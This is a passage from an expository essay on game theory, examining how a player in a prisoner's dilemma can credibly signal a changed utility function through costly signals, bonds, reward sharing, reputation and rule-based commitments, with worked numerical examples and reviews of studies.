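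Mimics may even look more trustworthy than cooperators. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell let students choose their partners. Each session had 14 students, seated in two groups of seven in view of one another. They first played five games with random, unidentified partners, which measured how often each student cooperated. In later games, members of one group chose partners from the other, either freely, in turn, or by bidding with their winnings.

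Cooperation was rare. In the first set of sessions, 13 of 132 students cooperated more than twice in the five opening games, and another 20 did so once or twice. In the second set, the numbers were 14 and 15 out of 102. Students who never cooperated were the most popular partners, although Myagkov and Orbell had expected choices of partner to be unrelated to how the partner behaved. When choice was free, these students went unchosen 7 per cent of the time in the first set and 8 per cent in the second, compared with 23 and 21 per cent for the most cooperative students. Those who never cooperated also attracted higher bids.

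Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors were better at seeming cooperative than the others were at detecting them. The two sets had only 13 and 14 regular cooperators, so other differences in appearance or manner might also explain the result. But the students who chose partners had money at stake and still did worse at finding cooperators than if they had chosen at random.

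## Why paying a cost is not enough to prove a change

If mimics can look at least as trustworthy as cooperators, Bill might try to convince Rose by making a sacrifice, such as buying her an expensive present or burning money in front of her. He hopes she will think that nobody would spend so much unless they were sincere. Economists and biologists have studied such costly signals for half a century, and their theory gives Rose little reason to believe this. A cost separates sincere agents from mimics only if it is higher for mimics relative to what each gains from trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, mimics gain more from trust, so a mimic would be willing to burn as much money as a sincere agent would.

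### What makes a costly signal honest

The economist Michael Spence introduced the theory in 1973 with a model of hiring. Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education they have. In Spence's example, some workers produce 2 and others 1, and education takes the more productive workers half as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. To earn 1 more, a less productive worker would have to put in effort worth 1.5, while a more productive one puts in only 0.75. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers are right to reward it even if it teaches nothing. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type.

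In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain displays such as the peacock's train. He argued that the train is a reliable sign of a male's quality because it is a burden that only a male with resources to spare can bear. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes Grafen's conclusion that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap".

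Critics now argue that Grafen misread his own model. In the model, a given signal is more costly for males in poor condition than for males in good condition. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) points out that this difference keeps the males honest, because a male in poor condition would lose more than he gained by exaggerating. The cost to an honest male is irrelevant. A difference in benefits can have the same effect. A hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging can be honest even if it takes the same effort from both.

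*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general mathematical version of this argument. Honesty depends on how a signaller's payoff changes when it exaggerates or understates its quality, not on the cost of the honest signal. That cost can be zero or even negative. A negative cost means that sending the signal benefits the signaller whatever the receiver does.

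Penn and Számadó consider the handicap principle simply wrong, and their paper *The Handicap Principle* (2019) describes how biologists came to accept it. The 2026 paper adds that decades of research have produced no unambiguous evidence for the principle, and that studies of its standard examples, including the peacock's train and deer antlers, have failed to confirm its predictions. Part of the dispute is about words, since some biologists had already redefined a handicap as a signal that costs low-quality signallers more. But the criticism still undermines the inference that Bill is sincere because he paid a lot. His signal could be honest even if it cost him nothing, as long as faking it would cost him enough.

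Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, apply the theory to cooperation itself. Members of a group can provide a benefit to everyone else, for example by sharing food or joining in the group's defence. They interact only once, so without some further reward nobody would do this. But each member also has a hidden quality, which is either high or low, and everybody wants a high-quality ally. Providing the benefit costs high-quality members c and low-quality members c′. If a share p of the group has high quality, and each alliance is worth s to the member chosen as an ally, an honest signaller expects to gain s/p, because only the high-quality members divide the alliances among themselves. Honest signalling is an equilibrium when

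c < s / p < c′.

If s is 1, c is 2 and c′ is 5, the share of high-quality members must lie between one fifth and one half. Below that range, each signaller attracts so many allies that low-quality members signal too, and above it, each attracts too few for signalling to be worthwhile. Gintis and colleagues also note that c may be zero or negative, as the later critics would expect.

In this model, quality is a fixed trait, such as skill at hunting, and a selfish but skilful hunter shares meat as readily as a kind one. Someone who sees the meat learns that the hunter is skilful, but not whether the hunter would betray a friend. Rose needs to know what Bill wants, which is much harder to show by paying a cost.

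### Why trust is worth more to a mimic

Suppose Rose has changed her utility function and will cooperate with Bill only if he sends a signal that costs him k. If she doesn't trust him, both defect and he gets 1. Her trust raises his payoff to 5 if he is sincere, a gain of 4, and to 6 if he is a mimic, a gain of 5.

| Cost of the signal | Does a sincere agent pay? | Does a mimic pay? |
|---|---|---|
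| **Below 4** | Yes | Yes |
| **Between 4 and 5** | No | Yes |
| **Above 5** | No | No |

Any cost high enough to deter a mimic also deters a player who has really changed. If the signal costs between 4 and 5, only mimics are willing to pay, so Rose should treat it as a warning. The same problem arises in every prisoner's dilemma, because betraying a cooperator always pays more than mutual cooperation. Raising the stakes doesn't help, since doubling all the payoffs doubles both the mimic's gain and the changed player's gain.

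To separate agents whose types are already fixed, the signal must lower a sincere agent's payoff by less than 4 and a mimic's by more than 5. For example, if it lowered them by 1 and 6 respectively, the sincere agent would end up with 4, and a mimic who sent it would end up with 0 instead of the 1 it could get by staying silent.

### Why the change itself must lower the cost

In Panchekha's model, Bill uses his original utility function to choose his type. If the signal costs k whether or not he changes his function, he gets 5 − k by changing it, signalling and cooperating, and 6 − k by keeping it, signalling and defecting. Faking is better by 1 whatever the signal costs, because k is subtracted from both payoffs. Rose can work this out, so she ignores the signal, and Bill then has no reason to send it.

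Now let the signal cost a for an agent that has changed and f for one that is faking, with both costs measured by the original utility function. Changing is at least as good as staying silent if 5 − a ≥ 1, and at least as good as faking if 5 − a ≥ 6 − f. So two conditions must hold:

a ≤ 4 and f ≥ a + 1.

For example, if the signal costs 0.5 after a real change and 2 without one, changing gives Bill 4.5 and faking gives him 4. He changes, even though faking would be better than the 1 he gets without Rose's trust. This condition is easier to meet than the one for separating fixed types, but it assumes that everyone can change. An agent that couldn't change would fake the signal, because faking gives it 4 instead of 1. If there are many such agents, the cost of faking has to exceed 5 again.

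For a signal to prove that Bill has changed his utility function, the change must reduce what the signal costs him by his original function, or make possible a signal that he could not otherwise give. Suppose he can signal by doing volunteer work, which costs him 2 by his original function. If he changed, he would come to enjoy the work. But when he decides whether to change, he still counts the work as a loss of 2, so changing is worth 3 and faking is worth 4, and he does better by faking. An involuntary expression of feeling would meet the second condition if people without the feeling could not produce it.

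### Signals from people who mean to stay

One proposed solution relies on long relationships. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which a costly apology, a courtship gift or a demanding religious ritual is worthwhile only for someone who intends to stay and cooperate. The cost comes first and the benefits arrive slowly, so a person who plans to cheat and leave cannot recover the cost.

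Suppose Rose and Bill will play n rounds, and Rose stops trusting him for good if he ever betrays her. Trust is then worth 4n to a Bill who always cooperates, but only 5 to one who betrays her at once. Any cost between 5 and 4n screens out the immediate betrayer. With five rounds and a signal that costs 10, Bill's total payoffs by his original utility function are:

| Bill's plan | Total over five rounds |
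|---|---|
| **Send no signal and defect throughout** | 5 |
| **Signal and betray Rose in the first round** | 0 |
| **Signal and betray Rose in the last round** | 16 |
| **Signal, change and cooperate throughout** | 15 |

Bill gets 1 more by waiting until the last round to defect than by really changing. This is the same gain as from faking in a single game, and it doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If Rose doesn't expect the betrayal, the signal still gets her four rounds of cooperation. If she does expect it, she will defect in the last round herself. Bill then has a reason to betray her in the fourth round instead, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

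The model in *Cooperation investments*, by Lie-Panis and Hilbe, has no known last round and comes closest to a signal that also changes the person who sends it. An actor meets one partner after another, and each partner knows whether the actor returned trust the last time someone gave it. A partner's trust is worth 1 to the actor, and returning it costs 0.9. Before meeting anyone, the actor can pay k to reduce this cost permanently to 0.5. This payment represents efforts such as learning a community's language or training for a role in a team.

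Half of the actors are patient and value a payoff in the next round at 75 per cent of an immediate one, while the other half are impatient and value it at 25 per cent. Without the investment, nobody returns trust, because doing so means giving up 0.9 and the next partner's trust is worth at most 0.75. With the investment, returning trust is worthwhile for patient actors but not for impatient ones. If partners can see the investment and k is between 0.25 and 1.5, only patient actors invest, so partners can safely trust anyone who has. An impatient actor would have to give up k for the chance to exploit one partner, which is worth only 0.25 at the time of investing. If k is below 0.25, both types invest, so partners cannot use the investment to tell them apart.

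Bill could approve of such an investment by his original utility function, because it reduces what he actually loses by cooperating, not just how bad cooperating feels. But it works only because later partners know his record. In a single game, he would still lose 0.5 by returning trust and gain nothing. Lie-Panis and Hilbe also simulated populations in which people copy successful strategies. Making investments visible led to cooperation under many more conditions, but only at moderate rates, and cooperation disappeared before costs reached the limits that the equilibrium analysis allows.

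Gifts can also work in a single encounter if a person who plans to leave doesn't care what the partner does. *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (Quillien, 2020) studies two people who each decide whether to stay in a joint project or walk away. If both stay, each receives a value between 0 and 1 that the other cannot see. Anyone who stays alone gets nothing, and anyone who walks away gets w regardless of what the other does.

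Doubt alone can make this project fail, because if I suspect that you will leave, I am more likely to leave, which gives you more reason to leave too. Once w exceeds one quarter, the only equilibrium is for everybody to leave, although many pairs would do better by staying. Suppose w is 0.3 and each person can first send a gift that costs the sender 0.05. In one stable equilibrium, everyone who values the project at more than about 0.38 sends a gift and then stays if the other person has sent one too. About 62 per cent of people send gifts, so roughly 38 per cent of pairs complete the project. In another, a gift means that the sender will stay whatever happens.

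These gifts are honest signals because someone who means to walk away gets w either way and would waste the 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a mimic gains 5 if Rose cooperates. Even in Quillien's game, the gift must have some cost. In his simulations, free gifts helped cooperation to start, but they did not keep it stable when w was above one quarter, because nothing selected against people who sent a gift and then left.

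A similar signal could help Bill and Rose after both have visibly changed. Suppose both still expect mutual defection, worth 1, and Bill then burns 3.5 in front of Rose. Betraying her is worth 4 under his changed utility function, so defecting would leave him with at most 0.5. Cooperating could leave him with 1.5, so Rose can infer that he intends to cooperate. Game theorists call this forward induction. The more Bill dislikes betrayal, the less he needs to burn. If betraying a cooperator is worth 1 or less to him, any small amount is enough. But an unchanged Bill would also burn 3.5, since betrayal would still leave him with 2.5. Rose can therefore infer Bill's intention from what he burns only if she already knows that he has changed.

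### Signals of a stake in the partner

Barclay and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't depend on future dealings. People often have a stake in someone else's welfare, for example because that person is a relative or helps to protect the group. Let V be the weight Bill gives to Rose's payoff compared with his own, where 1 means he values them equally, 0 that he is indifferent to her, and −1 that he gains whatever she loses. Bill can first help Rose at a cost to himself. Rose then decides whether to trust him, and he decides whether to repay her trust.

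With the running example's payoffs, Bill repays trust if V is above one fifth, the same degree of altruism at which he would hand over his cap. If he is trustworthy, winning her trust raises each of their payoffs by 4, so he would pay up to 4 + 4V for it. If he isn't, her trust raises his payoff by 5 and lowers hers by 1, so he would pay up to 5 − V. These figures assume that the help is useless to Rose. The next table compares them with the case where the help is worth 2 to her:

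| Bill's stake in Rose (V) | Repays trust? | Most he would pay, useless help | Most he would pay, help worth 2 to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | No | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| **0** | No | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **0.2** | Indifferent | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| **0.25** | Yes | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| **0.5** | Yes | 6.0 | 7.0 |

If the help is useless, it has to cost more than 5 to deter an indifferent mimic, and trustworthy people with a stake below one quarter won't pay that much. If some people are hostile, useless help has to cost more than 6, which only those with a stake above one half will pay. When the help is worth 2 to Rose, a cost just above 5.2 deters everyone who would betray her, and nearly everyone who would repay her is willing to pay it. Useful help is therefore a better signal here than pure waste, because the benefit to Rose makes helping more attractive to people who care about her but not to people who are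 hostile to her.

The model also predicts when Rose will ask for a signal. If her stake in Bill is above one fifth, she would rather trust him without a signal than risk missing the chance to cooperate. In the running example, signalling is therefore plausible only when Bill cares about Rose more than she cares about him.

Barclay and colleagues developed the model to explain meat-sharing among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Among the women, better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch, and generous women tend to hunt with other generous women. The women say that sharing creates trust, which extends to looking after one another's children. These observations fit the model, but they do not test whether the cost of sharing deters people who would betray that trust.

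The model separates people who already care from people who don't, but it gives Bill no reason to start caring. If he comes to care about Rose and then spends 5.2 on help that is worth 2 to her, he ends up with 5 − 5.2 = −0.2 by his original utility function. Faking would give him 0.8, and doing nothing would give him 1. A signal must cost more than 5 to deter an indifferent mimic, but by the original function a cooperator gains only 4 from trust. Once Bill cares, he considers the help worth giving because he also counts what Rose gains, but he decides whether to change by his original function, which leaves her gain out.

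Barclay and colleagues, however, mean the stake to be real. If Bill's income depended on Rose's success, his original utility function would already give him a reason to cooperate with her. His circumstances would have to change, but his wants could stay the same.

### Bonds and payments

A bond changes Bill's circumstances directly. Suppose Bill and Rose each deposit 2 with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who betrays a cooperator and returns it otherwise. This reproduces Panchekha's changed table exactly, as would a fine of 2 for betrayal. The bond also satisfies the conditions for a signal worth choosing, since a cooperator loses nothing and a betrayer loses 2. Rose no longer has to find out what Bill wants, only that the deposit exists and that he would lose it if he betrayed her.

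As in Panchekha's version, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. It disappears if the third party gives the forfeited deposit to the victim. The payoffs then become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whether the other agent cooperates (5 over 4) or defects (2 over 1), so neither agent has to guess what the other will do. However, compensation creates a new temptation, because after mutual cooperation an agent could falsely claim it was betrayed and collect 7 instead of 5.

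The third party must therefore be able to tell what both agents did. If it took the deposit of anyone who defected, Bill would effectively be an unconditional cooperator, and a Rose without a bond could exploit him. The third party doesn't have to detect every betrayal. A bond of size B deters betrayal if B times the probability of detection is greater than 1, so a bond of 2 works if the third party detects more than half of all betrayals. A bond of 10 works if it detects just over one in ten, but a cooperator wrongly found guilty would lose 10.

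Agents can also promise payments to each other. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) analyses games in which a leader publicly commits to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. To make the other player choose a particular action, the leader has to pay the most that player could gain by choosing differently. In the running example, this amount is always 1. If Rose is the leader, she can commit to cooperating and to paying Bill 1 if he cooperates too. She then gets 4 and he gets 6.

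But Rose can do better by committing to defect while paying Bill 1 to cooperate. He gets 0 from the game and 1 from her, which is no worse than defecting, and she keeps 5. She could add a tiny amount to make accepting better for him than refusing. Binding payments remove the doubt about what Bill will do, but they can lead to a very unequal outcome if only one side can commit.

### Exchanging a share of the rewards

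Bill and Rose could instead agree to give each other a fixed share of their earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) work out the smallest share that removes a social dilemma, so that cooperating is the better choice for every agent whatever the others do. They define the game's self-interest level as the largest share that agents can keep for themselves while still removing the dilemma.

If Bill keeps a proportion s of his earnings, betraying a cooperative Rose is worth 6s to him, because she earns nothing for him to share. Cooperating is worth 5, so he prefers it when s is below 5/6. If Rose defects, defecting gives him 1 and cooperating gives him 6(1 − s), his share of her 6. Cooperating is again better when s is below 5/6. At exactly one sixth exchanged, both agents are indifferent, and any larger share makes cooperation the dominant choice. If they exchange one fifth, for example,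 the table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| **Defect** | 4.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

An agent that keeps five sixths of its own earnings and receives one sixth of its partner's values a unit of the partner's earnings one fifth as much as a unit of its own. This is the stake at which Bill begins to repay trust in the model of Barclay and colleagues. But the agreement gives him that stake materially, so cooperating is rational under his original utility function. He also has good reason to sign. If Rose signs too, he gets 5 instead of 1, and if she refuses, the agreement doesn't take effect and he loses nothing.

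The share of rewards that players must give away to remove a dilemma depends on how many players there are and how they affect one another. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player dilemmas in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the others 3 in total. If the other two players split the 3 equally, everyone must give away at least two fifths of their rewards. If the whole 3 goes to the next player in a circle, one quarter is enough, as long as each player gives it to the player whose choice affects them. Sharing everything equally always removes the dilemma as they define it, because each player then does best by raising the group's total.

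Reward exchange requires a currency that all the agents value equally and a way to make the transfers binding. Bill can share money with Rose, but he cannot give her one sixth of his enjoyment of a red cap. To make transfers binding, Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, concern for reputation, or smart contracts (computer programs that carry out an agreement automatically). An enforcer has to measure what agents earn but doesn't have to judge what they did, which is an advantage over a bond when betrayal is hard to define. However, hidden income can undo the arrangement. If Bill and Rose exchange one fifth of their rewards, and Bill can hide more than 1 of the 6 he gets by betraying her but none of what he earns by cooperating, betrayal becomes his better choice again.

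*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests reward exchange in computer games that last for many steps. The players are AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, so they learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and a patch never recovers once it is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if some of the agents spend time cleaning a river.

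Willis and colleagues first trained the agents to maximise their own rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four managed the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. The researchers then continued the training while making the agents exchange larger and larger shares of their rewards, to see when they would stop acting selfishly. When each agent kept 33 per cent of its rewards, the group's total averaged 295 over five training runs. The total rose to 540 when each kept 29 per cent, and keeping less brought no further improvement. In Clean Up, the agents had to keep even less, between 25 and 29 per cent. One of them cleaned full-time, picking no apples and receiving only its share of what the others picked.

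These shares are far from the five sixths that agents can keep in the running example. The number of players explains part of the difference, because each agent divides what it gives away among six others. In Commons Harvest, an agent that keeps 29 per cent values another agent's apple about 40 per cent as much as its own, compared with a threshold of 20 per cent in the running example.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the whole group. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma, because the group's total reward was highest when one agent played selfishly. Exchanging rewards slightly reduced the group's total. Even selfish agents did better in the long run by eating the group-rewarding mushrooms, but they had trouble learning this because the benefit arrived much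 later.

The measured thresholds are probably stricter than some groups would need, because Willis and colleagues deliberately started with agents that had selfish habits. Agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate while keeping somewhat more of their own rewards, although they learned more slowly. The experiments also imposed the exchange on the agents, so they show how much sharing makes cooperation worth learning, but not whether self-interested agents would agree to the exchange or try to hide their rewards from it.

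## Commitments that hold across many games

Agents have to arrange bonds, payments and shared rewards separately for each dilemma. The "moral" agents of *Moral Prisoners* have a broader commitment, because others know that these agents will act in any game on whichever utility function best serves their original one. Gauthier's constrained maximisers adopt a disposition to cooperate, whereas moral agents have a policy for choosing what to want. In the running example, a moral Bill facing a moral Rose would acquire a distaste for betraying cooperators, but in another game he might acquire a different taste or none.

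### Moral agents and rational agents

Panchekha compares moral agents with the perfectly rational agents of game theory. Rationality, like morality, restricts an agent, which has to act rationally even when it would be better off if others expected it to act differently. Game theorists still study a world in which everybody is rational and everybody knows it. Panchekha regards that world as the end point of a slide towards rationality and thinks a world of moral agents deserves similar study.

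An agent that others believe to be rational gains nothing by secretly acting irrationally, but one that others believe to be moral gains 1 by secretly keeping its original utility function and betraying a cooperator. Panchekha wonders whether the commitment would have to be "unnaturally total" to withstand this temptation.

He also admits a technical difficulty in comparing utility functions when a game has several equilibria. Under his provisional rule, one function is better than another if every equilibrium under the first is at least as good, by the original function, as any equilibrium under the second. In the running example, a visible change never lowers Bill's payoff, so by this rule he should change. But the rule doesn't determine how strong his distaste should be. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria whether he values betrayal at 4 or at 0, so the rule doesn't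 rank either value above the other.

Panchekha is more confident that an agent should always judge new utility functions by its original one. Any function it could reach through a series of changes is available from the start, so judging by another standard can only make its choice worse. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example with two AI systems, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To create trust, both change their utility functions to value the two products equally. A powerful third system, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new function, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so both agree. The paperclip system ends up opposing the only thing it originally wanted, although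 it accepted each change voluntarily.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the system should have ruled out, at the first change, any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. But they add that partners will trust a new taste less if the next change could easily erase it. A moral agent constantly faces this difficulty because it chooses its utility function again for every game.

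A policy that covers all games has the advantage that Bill needs to establish it only once. Suppose an inspector charges 20 to find out for certain whether he has one. Rose's trust is worth 4 to a changed Bill in each game, so the inspection is too expensive for a single game but pays for itself after five. But somebody must be able to carry out the inspection, and Bill must be unable to drop the policy afterwards, or the inspector's report will be of little use to anyone he meets later.

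### What a record can show

A policy that applies everywhere also leaves a record. Panchekha considered this possibility after an experiment with learning programs failed. In *Learning Shame*, computer agents played the running example repeatedly. Each agent totalled what each action would have earned against its partner's past moves, and became more likely to choose the action with the higher total. If a partner had cooperated twice and defected once, for example, the totals were 10 for cooperating and 13 for defecting, so the agent would cooperate about 43 per cent of the time.

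With the original utility function, the agents learned to defect. When Panchekha gave both of them the changed function, they defected at first but later learned to cooperate. He then let each agent learn whether to feel shame, his term for the distaste for betrayal. They learned to defect, and their choices about shame drifted at random, because shame makes no difference to an agent that expects its partner to defect. Panchekha attributes this result to neither agent knowing whether the other felt shame, a problem that hidden changes also cause for rational agents.

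He suggests that an agent could instead feel shame in many kinds of games, so its behaviour in some would reveal the change to partners in others. He calls both this solution and involuntary blushing "pretty heavy-weight".

Suppose Rose thinks it equally likely that Bill has changed and that he is a mimic. She can look up how he has treated other cooperators. A changed agent always cooperates with them, and a mimic does so 70 per cent of the time. If the record contains n cooperative acts and no betrayals, the probability that Bill has changed is

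1 / (1 + 0.7ⁿ).

Rose is about 86 per cent sure that Bill has changed after five cooperative acts and 97 per cent sure after ten. A single betrayal reduces this to zero. If changed agents also betray someone by mistake 5 per cent of the time, ten cooperative acts and one betrayal leave her about 78 per cent sure. Bill then needs about six more cooperative acts to make up for the betrayal.

But a mimic who looks ahead has no reason to cooperate only 70 per cent of the time. Suppose everyone trusts Bill until he betrays someone, and nobody trusts him after that. A betrayal gains him 1 but loses him 4 in every later game, so even a selfish Bill will cooperate as long as another game is to come. His record will look exactly like a changed agent's, and Rose should remain 50 per cent sure of him after ten games or a thousand. If she wrongly assumes that mimics betray people 30 per cent of the time,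 she will be 97 per cent sure of him after ten games.

The mimic can then wait for a large prize. Suppose Bill and Rose meet in a game with 50 times the payoffs of the running example, and Bill expects to play ten ordinary games afterwards. Betraying Rose gains him 50 and loses him 40 in later games, so he betrays her. If m ordinary games remain, a mimic will betray its partner once the stakes are more than 4m times the usual ones. The mimic in the earlier five-round example had to wait for the last round, but a big enough prize makes betrayal worthwhile at any time.

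Rose can therefore learn more from the size of the temptations that Bill has resisted than from their number. If nine in ten mimics would have given in to a temptation, one refusal raises her confidence that Bill is not a mimic from 50 to 91 per cent, about as much as six or seven cooperative acts in the first example. He may still be a mimic waiting for a larger temptation. Resisting when he thought nobody would ever find out is also good evidence, because a mimic would then have had no reputation to protect.

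Miller and colleagues also doubt that reputation is enough when the immediate gain from dishonesty is large. They point out that an agent's ability to change its utility function can make its reputation less reliable. After betraying someone, the agent could visibly change and regain others' trust, so it has less to lose from the betrayal. If Bill could restore his reputation after two games with no other loss, he would lose only 8 from exposure in the example above, and a game with nine times the usual stakes would be enough to tempt him.

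### Whether people behave alike in different games

Bill's record in other games is useful to Rose only if the same disposition guides him in his game with her. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested this in 2014 with more than 1,400 people. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and again in games they played about four months later. The researchers called this tendency a "cooperative phenotype". It did not correlate with willingness to punish people who broke social norms.

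In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others. They also tended to trust strangers more and to judge moral dilemmas by duties rather than consequences. Cooperation was about equally stable over time in Norway and the United States, the two countries where the researchers could compare this.

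*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* reports an experiment in which the same people faced ten situations testing traits and behaviours including generosity, trustworthiness, coordination, free-riding and willingness to punish for the good of the group. People differed considerably from one another, but each tended to behave consistently, and different aspects of cooperativeness were correlated. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) also reports that people playing two-player games fall into a small number of consistent types.

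Even a moderate correlation could help Rose. Suppose half of all people cooperate in each of two games, and the correlation between their choices is 0.3. Then 65 per cent of those who cooperated in the first game also cooperate in the second, compared with 35 per cent of those who defected. Once Rose has changed her utility function, she needs at least an even chance that her partner will cooperate, so she should cooperate with people who cooperated in the first game and defect against those who didn't.

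But the correlation might not hold once people knew that she was using it. People in anonymous experiments have little reason to build a good record, so their choices in one game can reveal how they will behave in another. If they knew that future partners would look at those choices, selfish people would have a reason to cooperate in the first game too. The stakes in these experiments are also usually too small to show who would still cooperate when defecting could win them a large prize.

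### Rules that cover many games

In *Rule Rationality*, the economist Robert Aumann (2017) offers an explanation for why people might carry a disposition into games where it does not benefit them. He distinguishes choosing the best act in each situation from following the rule that works best overall in situations of that kind. His main example is an ultimatum game between strangers with $100 to divide. Most proposers keep no more than $65, and responders accept. When a proposer keeps $80, the responder usually refuses.

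Refusing $20 from a stranger you will never deal with again is a poor act, but Aumann thinks it follows from a good general rule, which is not to let other people mistreat you. Pride and a sense of insult make people follow the rule without working out its benefits each time. In his view, such rules come from evolution and learning, and people follow them mostly unconsciously.

If Bill also has to use one utility function everywhere, he might keep the changed one even in games where nobody can see it. Suppose all his partners are changed agents who can see his utility function in a share v of his games and trust him in the rest. This share has the same role as the earlier detection rate, so Bill does better by changing if v is above one fifth. Rose could then trust him in a game where she can't see his function, if she knew that he used the same one in all his games and that it was visible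 in more than a fifth of them.

Bill would do better still if he could use the changed function only in visible games. If 80 per cent of his games were visible, this would raise his average from 5 to 5.2. But he would have to tell the two kinds of game apart. He loses 4 if he defects when his partner can see that he is unchanged, but only 1 if he cooperates when he could have cheated unseen, so he should cheat only when he is more than 80 per cent sure that nobody can see. A general rule of cooperating may be the best policy for someone who can rarely be that sure, but it is less useful to an agent that is good at spotting the exceptions.

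In *Rule Rationality* (2015), Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter present a formal model in which players choose which games to treat alike. Before playing, each player sees how the other has grouped the games. One example has two equally likely games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9.5 and the cooperator gets 0. The second game has the same payoffs except that a lone defector gets only 8.5, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium.

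Players who treat the games separately defect in the first and at best cooperate in the second, for an average payoff of 5. If they treat the two as a single game, betrayal is worth 9 on average, the same as mutual cooperation gives each player, so cooperating in both games is an equilibrium. Neither has a reason to start distinguishing between the games, because the other would see this and both would defect in both games.

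The same method works in the running example if Bill and Rose sometimes play a second game, in which betraying a cooperator actually yields only 4. If d is the share of their games that are dilemmas, betraying a cooperator yields an average of 6d + 4(1 − d) = 4 + 2d. If a quarter of the games are dilemmas, the average is 4.5, so cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice. Grouping the games therefore has the same effect as a distaste for betrayal, but Bill doesn't need to acquire a new feeling. The method stops working if more than half the games are dilemmas.

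It also depends on Rose seeing how Bill groups the games. If he secretly told them apart, he could cooperate in the second game and still get 6 by betraying her in the dilemma. Heller and Winter find that when players cannot observe each other's groupings at all, they go back to choosing their best action in each game separately. Some real rules are fairly easy to observe because people announce them and apply them publicly. A shop may have a policy of refusing returns after the deadline, even in exceptional circumstances. An army that follows the Geneva Conventions on prisoners of war gives enemy soldiers less reason to fight to the death.

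A later paper, *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023), considers players who group payoffs instead of games. In its prisoner's dilemma, players treat every payoff of 10 or more as equally good. In the running example, Bill and Rose could also treat 5 and 6 as equally good. Betraying a cooperator would then be no better than mutual cooperation, so both could cooperate.

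This is equivalent to valuing betrayal at exactly 5, which stopped working in the earlier analysis as soon as observation was imperfect. Halpern and colleagues still find that cooperation can survive if the chance of seeing the other player's grouping is high enough. They ask only whether either player would gain by choosing a different grouping, while the earlier analysis added a few defectors to the population. Without those defectors, Rose can be certain that a partner whose preferences she can't see will cooperate, so she is willing to cooperate too.

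A single taste may also suit some games much better than others. In 2006, Werner Güth and Stefan Napel studied how inequality aversion evolves in an environment with more than one kind of game. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a general rule of honesty does harm. An agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if unsure. An agent known never to lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, an honest agent loses 5 on average. If everyone knows the agent might lie, it can't convince the attacker of anything and always loses 3.

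### Visible changes that hurt others

A player who adopts whatever tastes serve their original utility function will not always adopt kind ones. Halpern and colleagues find that, in a broad class of games, when both players group their payoffs, each treats the other better than a narrowly self-interested player would. But if only one player groups payoffs, and each player responds to more effort from the other by making less effort, the grouping works as a threat.

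Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, prove a much more general result for games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. They consider preferences that differ systematically from a player's real payoffs, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. In almost every such game, and for almost every such distortion, a player benefits from having some amount of it if others can see it. That amount may be negative, so a little altruism helps in one game and a little spite in another.

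The example of two people fishing in the same lake, from the discussion of preference evolution, shows why. Each normally puts in an effort of 4 and gets 16. If Bill raises his effort to 4.1 while Rose stays at 4, he loses only 0.01, because payoffs change very little near his best choice of 4. But if Rose knows that he will fish more, she cuts her effort to 3.975, which gains him about 0.05. A small distortion in the right direction therefore gains him more through her response than he loses directly.

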